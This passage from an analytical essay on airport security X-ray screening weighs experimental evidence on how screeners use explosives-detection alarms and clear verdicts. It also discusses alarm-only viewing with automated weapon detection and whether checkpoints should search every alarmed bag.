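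Delaying the alarm frames in the same way might make on-screen resolution safer, although Huegli and colleagues would prefer that staff search every alarmed bag. But participants who saw a correct computer mark late missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw it from the start. An airport that delayed its frames might therefore find more knives but miss more of the explosives that the machine had correctly marked.

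Airports may be able to test outside a laboratory whether an alarm frame leads screeners to miss a threat elsewhere in the bag. Where threat image projection inserts knives into images of bags with an explosives alarm, an authority could compare how often the same screeners find the knives with and without an alarm frame elsewhere in the image. The comparison would have to account for clutter, because a crowded bag may be both more likely to trigger a false alarm and harder to search.

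## Overriding a clear verdict

Whether anyone looks at the image after a clear verdict depends largely on what else the authority wants to find.

### Where the machine has the last word

In American checked baggage screening, the machine's clear verdict is final, because screeners see only the images with an alarm. This saves screeners a lot of work. TSA was screening 1.4 million checked bags a day in 2022, and looking at each image for ten seconds would take almost 3,900 hours a day. Guns and knives also matter less in the hold, where passengers can't reach them.

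Explosives detection software doesn't look for other prohibited items, which matter a great deal in the cabin, so at many checkpoints a screener views every image, whatever the machine's verdict. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires this for cabin bags wherever a checkpoint uses an explosives detection system, unless a second type of software analyses the image for other prohibited items. A screener who can't tell whether a bag contains a prohibited article must reject it or have it screened again, even if the explosives software has cleared it.

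The same regulation requires the machine to alarm when something in the bag prevents it from detecting explosives. A clear verdict should therefore also mean that the machine was able to check the contents.

### Relying on the machine, or not seeing the bomb

An omission error occurs when a person passes a threat because the machine gave no alarm. Huegli and colleagues (2022) attribute it to using the machine's verdict in place of one's own inspection. It happens mainly with machines that have a high hit rate, since people who rarely see the machine miss a threat stop watching for misses. They also cite research on other tasks, including electronic prescribing, in which omission errors became more common as the task became more complex.

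A screener may let a bomb through because the machine's clear verdict led them to pay less attention to the bag. A screener may also examine a cleared bag carefully and mistake the bomb for a harmless object, as they would have done without the machine. The two failures look identical in the results but need different remedies. Training in recognising bombs might help with the second, while the first calls for a way to keep screeners attentive to bags that the machine has cleared.

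To separate them, researchers would show the same images to screeners with and without the software, and count how many of the bombs left unmarked by the software each group missed. Any extra misses by the screeners with the software would be omission errors, while equal numbers would mean that the clear verdict made no difference.

Huegli and colleagues had some of the data for this comparison in 2022, because their group without software judged the same images of devices in trays as one of the groups with software. But their analysis of reliance covered only the two groups with software, so it did not show how many of the unmarked bombs screeners would have missed without it. For devices inside bags, the experiment had no group without software.

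### Unmarked bombs in electronic devices

The 2022 results on clear verdicts look alarming:

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked bombs that screeners passed | 60% | 82% |
| Clear verdicts on harmless images that screeners accepted | 91% | 97% |

Each screener saw only four unmarked bombs, and on average passed 2.4 of them with devices in trays and 3.3 with devices in bags. The published confidence intervals for the share passed are fairly narrow, at 54–66% and 76–89%, but they don't account for how screeners would do with four different bombs. The choice of bombs may matter a lot, because screeners' error rates differed by 23 percentage points between the two categories of device, and each screener saw only two unmarked bombs from each category.

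Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners relied too much on the machine. For devices in trays, their other results suggest that this overreliance was a small part of the problem.

Screeners aided by the machine accepted 58% of the true alarms and found 40% of the unmarked bombs, for a system hit rate of about 54%. Unaided screeners found significantly fewer of the same 16 bombs, so they missed more than 46%. If the four unmarked bombs were about as difficult as the other twelve, unaided screeners would have missed at least 46% of those too. Aided screeners missed 60% of the unmarked bombs, so reliance on the machine would account for at most about 14 of those 60 percentage points. Reliance would explain more of the misses if the unmarked bombs were easier than the rest, and less if they were harder.

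The results on harmless images also suggest that clear verdicts did not make screeners careless. Screeners with software rejected about 9% of the harmless images it cleared, while unaided screeners rejected roughly 5% of all harmless images. Had the verdicts made them careless, they would probably have rejected fewer than the unaided group. The software also did not measurably change how long screeners spent on harmless images, so there is no sign that they hurried through the cleared ones.

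It is harder to say what went wrong with devices in bags. On the same measures as for alarms, d′ (how well screeners told bombs from harmless images) for cleared images was about 1.1 with devices in trays and 1.0 with devices in bags. The response criterion rose from about 0.8 to 1.4, so the main difference was that screeners with the harder images were more willing to pass everything. They may have relied on the machine because they couldn't judge the images themselves, which is Huegli and colleagues' explanation. They may equally have become reluctant to reject bags because nearly everything looked confusing, in which case they would have done the same without a machine.

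These d′ values are also rougher than those for alarms. Every bomb was inside an electronic device, but only 14 of the 302 cleared harmless images showed any electronics. A screener who was just suspicious of electronics would therefore seem to have some skill at finding bombs.

Huegli and colleagues call the screeners' high reliance on clear verdicts rational, since most images without an alarm contained no bomb. In the earlier example of 10,000 bags, of which 1% hold bombs like these, the machine clears 25 bags with a bomb and about 9,000 without one, so only one cleared bag in 360 contains a bomb. Screeners who behaved like the group with devices in trays would find ten of the 25 unmarked bombs by overriding clear verdicts, but would also search about 810 harmless bags. By accepting alarms, the same screeners would find 43 or 44 bombs and search about 116 harmless bags.

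Overriding clear verdicts is therefore a very inefficient way to find bombs that screeners can barely recognise. It makes more sense when screeners are also looking for guns and knives, and when the bombs are easier to see.

### Complete bombs that screeners could recognise

The experiments of 2020 and 2025 used such bombs, and screeners found most of those that the machine had missed.

In CASRA's account of the 2020 experiment, screeners and the machine together detected at least 79% of IEDs, even when the machine marked only 21% of explosives. If screeners accepted every correct alarm on an IED, they must also have found at least 58 of every 79 IEDs that the machine left unmarked, or 73%. If they dismissed some correct alarms, they must have found more of the unmarked IEDs.

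The 2025 article by Huegli and colleagues states that screeners detected most of the unmarked IEDs but gives no separate rate. The machine marked 48 of the 64 IEDs, and the three groups had system hit rates of 90–93%, so screeners found at least 60–72% of the 16 unmarked IEDs.

| Experiment | Share of bombs that the machine marked | Share of unmarked bombs that screeners found |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, part-time machine | 21% | At least 73% |
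| 2025, three groups | 75% | At least 60–72% |
| 2022, devices in trays | 75% | 40% |
| 2022, devices in bags | 75% | 18% |

The machines in the 2022 and 2025 experiments were about equally accurate, but the bombs in 2022 were much harder to recognise. This is further evidence that whether a screener overrides a wrong clear verdict depends more on whether they recognise the bomb than on how much they rely on the machine. The evidence is not conclusive, because different screeners saw different images, and screeners may rely more on the machine when they can't judge an image themselves.

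The 2020 experiment by Huegli and colleagues also tested screeners without the software. According to the abstract, the software brought only small benefits where unaided performance was high, as it was for IEDs. If screeners had treated each clear verdict as proof that a bag was safe, software that left four in five IEDs unmarked would have clearly reduced the number they detected. But few people would rely on software that missed so many. The result doesn't show how screeners would behave with software that missed only one bomb in ten, where omission errors should be more common.

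The machine in the 2025 experiment was more realistic, but the experiment had no unaided group. The experiment also gave screeners good reason to keep looking, since about 3.5% of the cleared images contained an IED. At a checkpoint where 1% of images contain explosives, a machine with the same hit and false-alarm rates would miss explosives in about 0.3% of the images it cleared. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, so airport screeners may find a smaller share of unmarked bombs than these figures suggest.

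It is also uncertain which bombs real machines miss. Experts placed the frames by hand in the 2022 and 2025 experiments, so the unmarked bombs were not ones that an actual algorithm had missed. A second look is more useful than the experiments indicate if real machines tend to miss bombs that look obvious to a trained person, and less useful if machines and screeners tend to miss the same ones.

No published experiment appears to report separately how often screeners detect bare explosives that the machine leaves unmarked. In a 2020 experiment, screeners using the standard machine dismissed about half of its true alarms on bare explosives, even with a red frame showing where to look. There is little reason to expect them to do better without the frame.

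Screeners who take a second look at cleared bags therefore catch many complete bombs whose parts they are trained to recognise, as well as guns and knives. They catch a minority of bombs like those in the 2022 experiment, and probably few bare explosives. For these last two groups, detection depends mainly on the machine's hit rate, and telling screeners to look harder at cleared bags would mostly add searches.

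### Showing screeners only the alarms

Some manufacturers and authorities want to extend alarm-only viewing from hold baggage to the checkpoint. There it depends on automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS), which mark guns, knives and other listed objects. CASRA suggested in 2022 that combining APIDS with explosives detection could one day allow at least some cabin bags to pass without human inspection.

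The European regulation of 2023 already accepts analysis by such software in place of a screener's view. Under the regulation, screeners may resolve an alarm for a prohibited item to their own satisfaction, but an explosives alarm requires another method of screening. If an airport installed its explosives detection system before 1 July 2023 and uses it without the additional software, a screener may still resolve an explosives alarm, as long as the article's identity is clear.

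At a European checkpoint that adopted alarm-only viewing under these rules, screeners would therefore lose both kinds of override for explosives. They could not dismiss an alarm based on the image, and they would never see most of the bags the machine had cleared. They would mainly judge alarms for weapons.

The regulation provides for three standards of APIDS and leaves the details to a separate decision. According to *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, a web page by the manufacturer Smiths Detection, the required detection rises with each standard, while the share of mandatory random alarms falls. At Standard 3, according to the page, screeners would see the alarmed images plus 10% at random.

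Smiths Detection argues that alarm-only viewing has proved effective in hold baggage and that algorithms' performance doesn't suffer from fatigue or vary from day to day. It also says that algorithms have outperformed screeners in trials, but it names no trial and gives no figures. The comparison with hold baggage is weak because weapons are a much smaller concern there, and a system in which nobody looks at cleared bags produces little evidence of what it has missed. A lack of attacks doesn't show that the machines work well, since it could also mean that nobody has attempted one.

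### What would have to hold for it to be safe

Alarm-only viewing removes the screener's second look, so the new software has to find what that look would have found. For complete bombs, the condition can be written as a formula. Let *u* be the share of unmarked bombs that screeners find when they view every image, *r* the share of cleared images that they would still see at random, and *g* the share of bombs missed by the explosives software that the new software would mark. If staff search every bag with a marked bomb, alarm-only viewing finds at least as many bombs when:

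g + (1 − g) × r × u ≥ u, or g ≥ u × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − r × u)

The left side of the first expression adds the bombs the new software marks to those it misses but a screener finds in a randomly selected image. With 10% random viewing, the minimum for *g* is as follows.

| Unmarked bombs that screeners find now | Share that the new software must mark |
|---|---|
| 70%, roughly as with the complete bombs of 2020 and 2025 | 68% |
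| 40%, as with devices in trays in 2022 | 38% |
| 18%, as with devices in bags in 2022 | 16% |

Alarm-only viewing might barely change the detection of bare explosives, where screeners contribute least. To keep detection of complete bombs the same, however, the second program would have to recognise about two thirds of those that the first had missed. That may be possible, because Smiths Detection's website lists detonators among the objects that such software can identify. The software could therefore recognise some bombs by their parts, much as a screener does, but the manufacturer's claim doesn't establish how often it does so.

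Guns and knives need the same calculation, with *u* as the share that screeners find today. Because screeners would view only a tenth of the images the software cleared, it would have to detect nearly as large a share as they do. The more false alarms it raised, the less work the arrangement would save. If, in an invented example, the explosives software alarmed on 5% of harmless bags and the other software on 15%, independently of each other, the two would flag about 19%. Screeners would view those images and a random tenth of the rest, or about 27% of images.

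The random images help only if screeners examine them properly. A screener who can tell that an image was chosen at random knows that two programs have found nothing in it, a situation in which omission errors would be expected. The formula assumes that screeners do as well on these images as they do now. An authority could test this assumption by using threat image projection to add threat items to some of the random images.

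However, projection can't show what the software misses if it adds the item after the software's verdict. To find that out, an authority has to send real objects or simulated bombs through the machine. Random viewing would also reveal some missed knives, since passengers do carry them, but almost never a missed bomb, because real bombs are so rare.

Huegli and colleagues were more cautious in 2025. They expected software that flags guns and knives to improve detection but, like CASRA in 2021, still advised that screeners inspect the images themselves.

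### Approvals and trials in 2025 and 2026

European approval of this software is at an early stage. The European Civil Aviation Conference publishes a list of the systems that have passed its common evaluation process (ECAC, 2026). On 28 July 2026, the list contained products from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, with first entries dated January and April of that year. Both had reached Standard 1, the lowest of three standards.

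Each entry in ECAC's list covers a particular combination of scanner, software version and trays, and the list records later changes to that combination. This is a useful safeguard, because an update could alter what the software detects. But the list doesn't include hit rates or false-alarm rates, so an outsider can't use it to check whether the software meets the condition for *g*.

It is also unclear how much image viewing an airport can give up under Standard 1. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reports that the approval covers "alarm-only screening workflows". SeeTrue claims in a press release that its Standard 1 software, together with approved CT scanners, allows operation with images "on alarm only". Yet the Smiths Detection page, apparently written while testing for Standard 1 was still under way, linked alarm-only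 viewing to Standard 3. Most likely, Standard 1 permits alarm-only viewing but with a larger share of random images than Standard 3. If that share is high, screeners would still look at many cleared bags, and "alarm-only" would overstate the reduction in viewing.

The Canadian Air Transport Security Authority (CATSA) began collecting data with such software in December 2025, on a multi-view X-ray machine at Toronto Pearson airport, according to its publication *Beyond the Checkpoint*. CATSA is reviewing the data for detection performance and false alarms, and has set up a working group to guide further evaluation and airport trials.

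Research on how screeners work with the new software has barely begun. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) tested with 33 participants whether giving screeners facts about the software improved their understanding of it and their trust in it. At a checkpoint with two programs, screeners will need to understand which threats each clear verdict covers. Trust is a less useful measure than understanding, because it poorly predicted screeners' acceptance of clear verdicts in 2022.

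No authority appears to have compared, in published work, the threats a checkpoint finds when screeners view every image with those it finds when they view only the alarms. Such a comparison would need to use the same test objects in both cases and report results separately for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, because a single average could hide a fall in detection of complete bombs if detection of knives rose.

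## The argument for searching every alarmed bag

The Swiss group that ran most of the experiments on explosives alarms wants airports to search every alarmed bag, either through an automated decision or under a strict instruction to screeners. The argument needs four premises:

1. Screeners who may dismiss alarms dismiss many true ones.
2. Secondary search finds the explosive that the machine has marked.
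3. Checkpoints can cope with the extra searches.
4. Screeners go on inspecting the rest of the image, and the images of cleared bags, as carefully as before.

### What happened when screeners could not dismiss alarms

In 2018, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi, Mendes and Schwaninger compared the procedures in two experiments, reported in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*. Screeners from two international airports worked with no explosives software, with software whose alarms they could dismiss, or with software that sent every alarmed bag to search. Sending every alarmed bag to search gave the best detection. It also led to slightly more searches of harmless bags, an increase the researchers judged acceptable for an airport. The abstract gives no figures for either difference.

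Sterchi (2019), in *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, found that when screeners could dismiss alarms, the software measurably helped only inexperienced screeners, and only with complete bombs (IEDs). Detection of bare explosives rose only when screeners could not dismiss the alarm.

Those experiments used single-view machines. With the multi-view machines simulated in 2020, the more accurate software improved screeners' detection of bare explosives even though they could dismiss its alarms, but they still detected fewer than the machine alone. The contrast between experienced and new screeners is also harder to interpret, because the screeners in 2018 differed in how familiar they were with such software as well as in years of work.

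The scoring may have favoured the automated decision. If the researchers counted a bag as detected once it went to secondary search, as is usual in this research, the automated decision got credit for every true alarm and could not score below the machine's own hit rate. That would make the ranking less informative, but the experiments also measured how far screeners fell short of the machine when they had the choice, which nobody could have worked out in advance.

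### Four procedures compared

The 2022 experiment with bombs in electronic devices allows a fuller comparison. Huegli and colleagues described four procedures that an airport could adopt, depending on whether passengers take electronics out of their bags and whether screeners may dismiss alarms. They tested the two with dismissals. The results for the other two follow from the same averages, because searching every alarmed bag simply raises the share of true alarms accepted to 100%. With devices in trays, the system hit rate changes like this:

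Screeners may dismiss alarms: 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.54

Staff search every alarmed bag: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.85

| Electronics | Alarmed bags | Bombs sent to search | Harmless bags sent to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| In trays | Screeners may dismiss alarms | 54% | 9% |
| In bags | Screeners may dismiss alarms | 39% | 3% |
| In trays | Staff search all of them | 85% | 17% |
| In bags | Staff search all of them | 80% | 12% |

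The last column uses the published machine false-alarm rate of 9%, which covers all images without bombs, including those with guns or knives. On images without any prohibited item, the machine alarmed 10% of the time, and using that rate would raise the bottom two figures to 18% and 13%. The table also assumes that screeners would treat cleared bags as they did in the experiment. It counts bombs in bags sent for search, which equals the number found only if every search succeeds.

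Huegli and colleagues recommend the procedure in the bottom row. It finds far more bombs than having passengers unpack their electronics and letting screeners dismiss alarms. It finds slightly fewer bombs than having passengers unpack their electronics and searching after every alarm, but it requires fewer searches and lets passengers leave their electronics packed.

If 1% of bags hold bombs like these, the same averages from that experiment imply that about one alarmed bag in 13 contains a bomb. Among the alarmed bags that screeners dismiss, the figure is still one in 26 with devices in trays and one in 21 with devices in bags. A dismissal therefore cuts the chance of a bomb only by about half. If an alarmed bag was worth searching before the screener looked at it, it is probably still worth searching afterwards.

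Screeners also send some cleared bags to search, and only about one in 82 of those holds a bomb with devices in trays, or one in 61 with devices in bags. For finding bombs, the airport would do better to search the bags that screeners release after an alarm than the ones they pick out after a clear verdict. (Screeners pick out many of the latter because they suspect a gun or knife, which is a separate reason to search them.)

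All this concerns bombs that screeners could barely recognise. The premise that screeners dismiss many true alarms is much weaker for bombs with visible components. In the 2025 experiment, screeners missed only 7–10% of the IEDs and, as CASRA stresses, kept false alarms at an acceptable level. Even if every miss had been a dismissed alarm, searching all alarmed bags would have caught at most another 7–10% of the IEDs.

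| Explosives | Sent to search with dismissals | Sent to search if staff search every alarmed bag |
|---|---|---|
| Bare explosives, standard machine (2020) | At most 57% | At least 86% |
| Bombs in devices, in bags (2022) | 39% | 80% |
| Bombs in devices, in trays (2022) | 54% | 85% |
| Complete bombs (2025) | 90–93% | 90–100% |

The upper rows matter because an authority cannot choose which explosive an attacker brings, although a defender of dismissals might say that only the bottom row matters because a complete bomb is the immediate danger. The software is also there mainly for material that people fail to recognise, so a procedure that loses a third or more of the marked explosives in the upper rows defeats much of the software's purpose.

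### Whether checkpoints can absorb the searches

The evidence on capacity comes from *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput* (Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2016), a conference paper presented in 2015. It simulated a checkpoint as a sequence of events, such as a bag leaving the X-ray machine or an officer starting a trace test, each of which changes what can happen next. The stages affect one another, so capacity can't be calculated by simple multiplication. For example, a trace test slows the flow of passengers only if it takes an officer away from searching bags and a backlog builds up.

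CASRA's *Science & Security March 2018* (2018) describes the simulation's design. The researchers took their parameters from an experiment with screeners and an analysis of the work at checkpoints. They tested 15 false-alarm rates for the machine, three groups of screeners and three durations of trace detection. They simulated 200 hours for each of 192 conditions, a total of 38,400 hours of screening, which would have taken about six years at a real checkpoint.

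According to Sterchi's thesis, throughput fell as the machine's false-alarm rate rose. Faster alarm resolution and screeners who raised few false alarms themselves offset some of the loss. CASRA concluded in 2021 that an airport could resolve every alarm by trace detection or manual search without extra staff if about 5% of bags needed it, but that searching 20% would be impractical.

An example with invented figures shows why the step from 5% to 20% matters. Suppose a lane handles 200 bags an hour and each trace test takes two minutes. Testing 5% of the bags takes 20 minutes of each hour, which an officer with other duties can probably fit in. Testing 20% takes 80 minutes, so one officer can't keep up even with no other duties. The queue at the search table then grows until it holds up the belt.

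Both results for searching every alarm in the 2022 example fall between those limits. Huegli and colleagues considered the system false-alarm rates in their experiment, which reached about 9%, feasible in practice. Their published work doesn't show whether 12–13% or 17–18% would also be feasible, so their evidence on capacity doesn't fully support their recommendation for multi-view machines. Some airports could search every alarmed bag with their current staff, and others would have to hire more people or accept longer queues.

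CT machines could close this gap. If the machine's false-alarm rate were 5% and screeners treated cleared bags as they did in 2022, staff would search about 8% of harmless bags with electronics left inside, and about 14% of harmless items with electronics in trays. The first figure is within the range that Huegli and colleagues called feasible, which is a good reason to combine CT with letting passengers leave their electronics packed.

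It is harder to establish whether CT machines have reached 5%, because that figure was originally an expectation, stated in February 2020. In 2025, Huegli and colleagues still gave the higher rates of multi-view machines as the reason some countries keep on-screen resolution.

Smiths Detection describes European standard C3, which requires CT at the checkpoint, as a step towards fully automated screening, but gives no false-alarm rate for it. The company also says that passengers can leave liquids and gels in their bags at this standard. These can set off false alarms, so a machine might raise more of them on bags with liquids inside than its results on other bags suggest. The public case for a 5% rate still seems to rest on expectations and assurances, and an airport should measure the rate on its own passengers' bags before planning its staffing around that figure.

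### How reliable the search is

Secondary searches miss some explosives, but this lowers the number found both when every alarmed bag is searched and when screeners can override alarms. If searchers find 80% of the explosives that reach them, searching every alarmed bag still finds more, because more explosives reach the searchers. The misses are an objection only if the extra searches make each search less effective.

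Searching every alarmed bag shifts the false alarms from screeners to searchers, and the cry-wolf effect might shift with them. In the 2022 example, the advantage would disappear if searchers went from finding every bomb to finding fewer than 63% when devices were in trays, or fewer than 49% when devices were in bags. Searchers would have to become very careless for that to happen. For complete bombs like those of 2025, where the gain is at most 10 percentage points, a much smaller decline would erase the advantage.

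Direct evidence on careless searchers is scarce, and the closest evidence concerns other kinds of alarm resolution. A National Academies report from when the Federal Aviation Administration still certified American machines warned that operators make frequent, quick decisions and tend to clear alarms, because tests are infrequent and bombs are even rarer. It called the chance of missing a bomb during alarm resolution "not insignificant". A related National Academies chapter added that the combined detection performance of operator and machine is sensitive to how fast they have to work.

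Research on computer security supports the same conclusion. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people judged whether simulated alarms meant a real attack on a network. One group had trained on alarms of which 52% were true, the other on alarms of which only 12% were. Both then judged alarms of which 32% were true. The group trained on mostly false alarms found fewer attacks and raised more false alarms than the other group, even though true alarms were now more common than in its training.

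The effect may be weaker at a search table, for two reasons. A searcher who uses a trace detector gets a chemical reading and does not have to recognise the explosive by its appearance. Carelessness would mainly affect how well the searcher takes the sample, and training and supervision can correct poor sampling more easily than an inability to read an image.

The other reason is that searchers already work almost entirely with harmless bags. In the example of 10,000 bags with devices in trays, bombs make up 5.5% of the searched bags when screeners may dismiss alarms and 4.8% when staff search every alarm. With devices in bags, the share falls from about 10% to 6%. In practice, the share is close to zero under either procedure, because bombs from threat image projection exist only on the screen. Searchers meet explosives only in covert tests, which are rare. Searching every alarm would hardly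 change how often searchers find explosives, but it would give them more work, and haste seems more likely to cause mistakes than an even lower expectation of finding something.

Trace detectors also raise alarms when there is no threat. The National Academies distinguish false positives from nuisance alarms, where the detector correctly identifies a substance but its source is harmless. Fertiliser can cause a nuisance alarm, and so can a police officer who handles explosives at work. More searches will produce more of these alarms, and each takes longer to deal with than a test that raises no alarm.

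Screeners of American hold baggage also shorten the searches of bags they don't clear. According to the National Academies, when the machine marks several objects in one bag, the screener may clear some of them on the image and leave only the rest for staff in the inspection room. Without on-screen resolution, those staff would have to check every marked object, so they would have more bags to search and more objects to check in some of them.

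Certification does not fill the gap in the evidence, because it tests only the machine and not the people who resolve alarms on screen or search bags. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, American specifications set a minimum hit rate for each category of explosive, a higher minimum for the average hit rate and a ceiling on false alarms. An authority that changes its procedure could get the missing figure from covert tests, by recording how many test objects reach the search table and how many of those the searchers find, before and after the change.

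### Whether screeners would keep looking

In 2025, Huegli and colleagues recommended an automated decision or clear instructions, partly to avoid the harm from miscues. Either measure prevents that harm only if staff search the whole bag or a screener has examined the rest of the image, because a trace test of the marked object won't find a knife elsewhere in the bag. An airport that uses quick trace tests to keep the queue short therefore still needs someone to look at the images of alarmed bags.

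Detection in cleared bags depends even more on the screener. But in the 2022 example, screeners contributed only 10 of the 85 percentage points of detection with devices in trays and about 5 of the 80 with devices in bags. If screeners had stopped looking for bombs altogether, the machine would still have sent 75% of the devices to search, well above the 54% and 39% achieved when screeners could dismiss its alarms.

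For complete bombs, the same loss of attention would reverse the result. Screeners in 2025 raised the hit rate from the machine's 75% to 90–93%. If staff searched every alarmed bag but screeners came to rely on the machine to find bombs, the hit rate would fall back towards 75%. To match on-screen resolution, screeners would have to keep finding 60–72% of the unmarked bombs. They could easily lose interest in explosives once they had no say over alarms, so an authority with good screeners should worry most about the assumption that they would stay attentive.

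CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes a related eye-tracking experiment, meant to test, among other things, whether screeners focus less when software highlights guns and knives for them. A similar experiment could compare how much of a cleared image screeners search with and without permission to dismiss explosives alarms. Until someone does this, the sensible precaution is to keep simulated bombs in the images screeners see and to tell them that the machine misses some bombs.

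### The case for letting screeners decide

Airports let screeners override alarms so that they can clear false ones, and screeners do this well. In 2022 they cleared 87–92% of false alarms, and no other measure saves a checkpoint as many searches without a new machine. Screeners also override few correct alarms when the explosives are complete bombs with visible parts.

Both points are stronger for hold baggage. Passengers can't assemble a bomb there during the flight, so the main threat is a complete bomb, the kind that trained screeners recognise best. Searches also take more work, because the owner is elsewhere and staff have to open, repack and return the bag before the flight leaves. The United States has 1.4 million checked bags a day, so each additional percentage point searched means 14,000 more searches, or almost 1,200 hours of work a day if each took five minutes.

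On-screen decisions may also improve. A fixed protocol helped screeners in the experiment on hold baggage. According to the National Academies, TSA told the committee that studied false alarms in 2013 that part of the problem was that screeners lacked the information they needed to resolve alarms correctly. CT gives screeners images that they can rotate, although *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger, 2019) notes that these have a lower resolution than conventional X-ray images.

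Another possibility is a more informative alarm. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested one in a simulated subway checkpoint, with students looking for guns, knives, scissors and cutters. One version of the software labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe", and another added two labels for less certain cases. With two labels, the students' d′, a measure of how well they told dangerous bags from harmless ones, was about 70% higher than that of the software alone when the software was right 70% of the time, but only 11% higher when it was right 90% of the time. With four labels and the most accurate software, the students did worse than the software alone (a d′ of 1.87 against 2.56).

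Zhou's results are useful because they come from outside the Swiss group, and they suggest that a person adds less as the machine gets better. They also count somewhat against the hope that graded alarms would let screeners pick out the true ones. But only 18 students took part, six at each level of accuracy, and none of them looked for explosives, so a larger experiment with professionals could easily overturn the results.

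A compromise would be to keep dismissals but ask screeners to be more cautious. Sterchi's thesis reports that screeners can change how readily they call something suspicious, and that they find more unfamiliar threats when they do so more readily. However, it also reports that threat images vary much more than harmless ones in how suspicious they look, so catching more threats this way leads to many more false alarms. If the same is true when screeners judge machine alarms, those who accept 58% of true alarms and 13% of false ones would have to accept about 75% of the false ones to reach 90% of the true ones. Dismissals would then save only about a quarter of the searches and still let through a tenth of the bombs the machine had marked.

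On this evidence, the argument for searching every alarmed bag is strong for cabin baggage, especially with machines that raise few false alarms. It is weaker for hold baggage, where an authority can reasonably let trained screeners dismiss alarms under a protocol. An authority that does this should use simulated bombs to test how many true alarms its screeners dismiss.

### Why the limit is a PPV of one half

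CASRA's advice to search every alarmed bag depends on the PPV, the share of alarms that are true. In 2021, it recommended giving screeners clear instructions to do so if the PPV is below .5. This suggests that screeners could decide for themselves with a machine that has a higher PPV.

At real checkpoints, the condition makes no difference. Even with simulated explosives in 1–2% of images, PPV was between 4% and 25% for the machines considered earlier, including a CT machine with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The rule therefore means searching every alarmed bag, whichever of these machines is used, and an authority can follow it without calculating PPV.

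The experiments also did not find that anything changes at a PPV of .5. In 2020, screeners working at that PPV still dismissed enough true alarms on bare explosives to bring the system's hit rate below the machine's. In 2025, screeners did well with a PPV of .6, when the bombs were easy to recognise. Both results fit the view that the kind of explosive matters at least as much as PPV, so an authority with an exceptionally accurate machine would still have to test its screeners on bare explosives before letting them dismiss alarms.

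CASRA bases the rule on the cry-wolf effect. This justifies taking the decision away from screeners, but it doesn't show that the searches are worth their cost, which depends on how rare bombs are. A low PPV would seem to be a reason for fewer searches, because the rarer true alarms are, the less likely each search is to find a bomb.

Suppose one bag in a million held a bomb like those of 2022. Searching every alarmed bag would then mean 200,000 to 250,000 more searches of harmless bags for each additional bomb that reached the search table. At two minutes each, those searches would take roughly 7,000 to 8,000 hours, which few people would think too much to save an aircraft. If only one bag in a billion held a bomb, the searches would take 7 to 8 million hours, and an authority could reasonably ask whether the same money would prevent more deaths elsewhere. These estimates don't include the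 attackers whom thorough searches deter, and nobody knows how many there are.
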